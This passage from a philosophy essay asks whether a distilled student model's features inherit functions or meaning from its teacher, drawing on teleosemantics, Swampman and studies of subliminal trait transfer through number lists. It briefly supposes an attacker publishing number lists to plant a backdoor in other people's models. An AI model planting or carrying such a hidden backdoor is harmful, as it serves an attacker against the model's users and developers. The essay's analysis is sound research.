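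The signal that passes from teacher to student also doesn't seem to consist of ordinary associations, such as the one between the number nine and a cat's nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. This should have blurred learned associations, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

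Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. They found that students imitate a steering vector if the teacher was steered, but not if it was prompted. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the trait prompt caused, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a working steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers.

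A single vector works less well for skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student on the usual whole-number inputs. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, it explained 11 per cent of the variation, compared with 29 per cent for the student.

It is also unclear what these students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that favour an animal cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of the animal. Blank and colleagues mention that a student of a teacher that favours cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which suggests a preference. The trait can also change during transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical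 to the teacher's.

### Where could the student's functions come from?

Suppose developers reward a teacher model only for correct answers. One of its features responds to errors in its reasoning, and training linked this feature to writing "Wait" because rechecking led to more correct answers. A separate feature makes the teacher write "Wait" after long divisions, including correct ones, though training never favoured it for this. A student trained only to imitate the teacher's text has one feature that makes it write "Wait" both at errors and after correct long divisions. Whether the student's feature is mistaken when it is active after a correct division depends on where the feature's function comes from.

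If the developers had copied the teacher's weights, the copy would have the teacher's error feature, with the same function. In Millikan's theory, direct proper functions pass to copies in this way. If the copied feature responded to a correct division, it would misrepresent the division as an error.

A student with its own pretraining contains no copy of its teacher's weights. No part of DeepSeek-R1's weights went into the distilled Llama model, which is far smaller and has a different design. The student reproduces a behaviour, writing "Wait" at certain points. Millikan's theory also covers learned behaviours and words, so this behaviour could inherit the function of leading to correct answers. The feature behind it could not, because it wasn't copied from the teacher, much as a child who learns a word from its parents reproduces the word but not their neurons.

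Subliminal learning comes closer to copying a feature. Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random steering vectors from their teachers, so a different vector in the teacher produces a different one in the student. But a cat vector spreads to the student because of its effect on numbers, not its effect on talk about cats. If the student's vector inherits any function, it is to produce those numbers. The preference for cats is a side effect, like digit recognition in Kitkana and Arora's student.

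A distilled model's features probably don't get derived functions from its teacher. Training selected the teacher for solving problems, which it does by writing solutions rather than by producing features in other models. This would change if developers rewarded the teacher for how well its students performed.

The developers are a better candidate for the source of a feature's function, because they use distillation to make a model that answers correctly. A feature that distillation produced could then have the derived function of contributing to correct answers, and responding to a correct division would be a failure. A feature left over from the student's pretraining would not gain this function, because distillation didn't produce it. The developers' purpose is also too general to settle what a feature represents, since a feature for errors and a feature for fractions could equally have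 the function of contributing to correct answers.

On this view, if someone publishes number lists to plant the French backdoor in other people's models, the backdoor has the function of serving the attacker. It has no such function in a student that acquired it by accident.

**The student's own selection.** Suppose the teacher writes "Wait" after 80 per cent of correct long divisions. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 there, because it has found no error, its average loss at these positions is

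−(0.8 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.9) ≈ 1.86

If the student gives "Wait" the teacher's probability of 0.8, the loss falls to 0.50. Training therefore favours a feature that responds to correct long divisions as well as to errors, so its response to a correct division is not a mistake.

The student's features need not all be about the teacher's behaviour. Training favours whatever helps predict the teacher, and if the teacher usually writes "Wait" because of an error, tracking errors helps predict when it will. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that training on prediction can select states because they track the board in a game. The student could also have learned two features, one for errors and one for long divisions, each linked to "Wait", and neither would need to represent the teacher. Selection for imitation gives a student's feature a different standard of correctness from the teacher's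 feature only where the teacher's behaviour doesn't match the facts.

Developers can narrow this gap by filtering the teacher's text. Shi and colleagues, for example, kept only solutions with correct answers. If a teacher solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, a student trained on all the teacher's attempts does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.6, while one trained only on the correct attempts does best by giving it a probability of 1. Filtering therefore makes training favour correct answers, though it wouldn't remove the needless checks, because they don't make the final answer wrong.

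### A network with the right weights and no history

Davidson's Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, tests all three accounts. A network that had the teacher's exact weights by luck would write "Wait" in the same places as the teacher. But none of the accounts gives its features a function or content, because nobody copied the network, nothing with a function produced it, and no training selected its features. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to theories that base content on history.

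Millikan accepts the conclusion. She argues that an accidental double of a person has something that looks like a heart, but pumping blood is not its function, just as fool's gold is not gold. Her theory is meant to explain what functions are, as chemistry explains what water is, so imaginary cases that conflict with our use of the word "function" don't refute it. In reality, complex organisation is a reliable sign of a history of selection. The chance network is very unlikely, since a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each would need 128 billion bits to come out right.

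Exact duplicates are common in AI because people often copy models. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses such duplicates to argue against the view that only training on human feedback connects a model's words to the world. Fine-tuning a model that is already optimal leaves it unchanged, so the view implies that the fine-tuned model's words refer to things while those of an identical copy that was never fine-tuned do not.

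If copying counts as reproduction, much of the difficulty disappears, because every copy made after a training stage inherits the functions from that stage. A problem remains when a model is copied before a fine-tuning stage that ends with the same weights it started with. The maintenance rule gives the copy and the fine-tuned model the same functions, unless training moved some weights and then moved them back because the model did worse.

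Other philosophers avoid the problem by defining function without appeal to history. Timothy Schroeder holds that a part gets its function from a system that currently regulates it toward some state. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is whatever effect of it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Hundertmark objects that both theories rely on what a system would do under certain conditions. If these are the actual conditions, a representation loses its content whenever they are unfavourable. If they are standard conditions, past selection or design is plausibly what makes them standard, so the theories still depend on history.

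The same choice arises for a model whose error feature leads to useful corrections only in chat format. If actual conditions count, the feature stops representing errors when someone leaves out the chat template. If standard conditions count, the obvious reason to include the template is that developers trained the model with it, but the chance network has no such training history. A defender could choose the conditions in which the network performs best, but would then have to explain what the network is supposed to do.

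A more realistic case is a student that starts from the teacher's starting weights and ends up close to the teacher's final ones. Because the two models have different training histories, a selected-effect theory may assign different contents to their nearly identical features. This is odd if content is supposed to explain what the models do, since they do almost the same things, but it makes more sense if content is supposed to explain why they do them. For example, the teacher's needless "Wait" is a by-product that its reward allowed, while the student's training rewarded it directly.

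### Does meaning come with the text?

A student's words may have meaning even if its features don't. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider a page of a biography that blows into a photocopier. "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet, because the copy has the right causal connection to the author's original. They argue that a language model's new sentences can also inherit meaning, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions, as long as the process that generates them is sensitive to whether the training text was intelligible. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* goes further, arguing that a model without contentful mental states could use words meaningfully in its own right, because it depends on an existing language.

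If the student writes "There is an error in step 3", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, even though the teacher stands between the student and the human authors. The sentence is false if step 3 is correct, even if the teacher would have written the same thing. The feature that triggered it may still be correct by the standard of the student's training, which was to match the teacher, so a sentence and the feature behind it can differ in correctness.

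Inherited meaning also can't explain subliminal learning, in which a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The number 087 in such a list means 87, and no convention connects it with owls.

The reference of a newly invented name is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald point out that when a model names something new, its training text cannot have supplied the reference. They think beliefs and intentions would explain this easily, if models have them. The reference is easier to explain when a student repeats a name its teacher invented, because the student was trained on the teacher's text. The student's use of the name refers to something if the teacher's did.

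Søgaard thinks that meaning has both internal and external sources. Colour words may get their meaning mainly from structure inside the model, and proper names mainly from chains of use. External sources explain less about a model's features than about its outputs. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit, which learned to match the credit scores human assessors had given to millions of people. This is close to distillation with human teachers. When SmartCredit gives a customer named Lucie a score of 550, Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the score is about credit risk because of its causal history. Lucie then points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The assessors never used such a number, so it has no meaning to inherit from them. If it represents anything, that must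 be because of what the rest of the network does with it or why training produced it.
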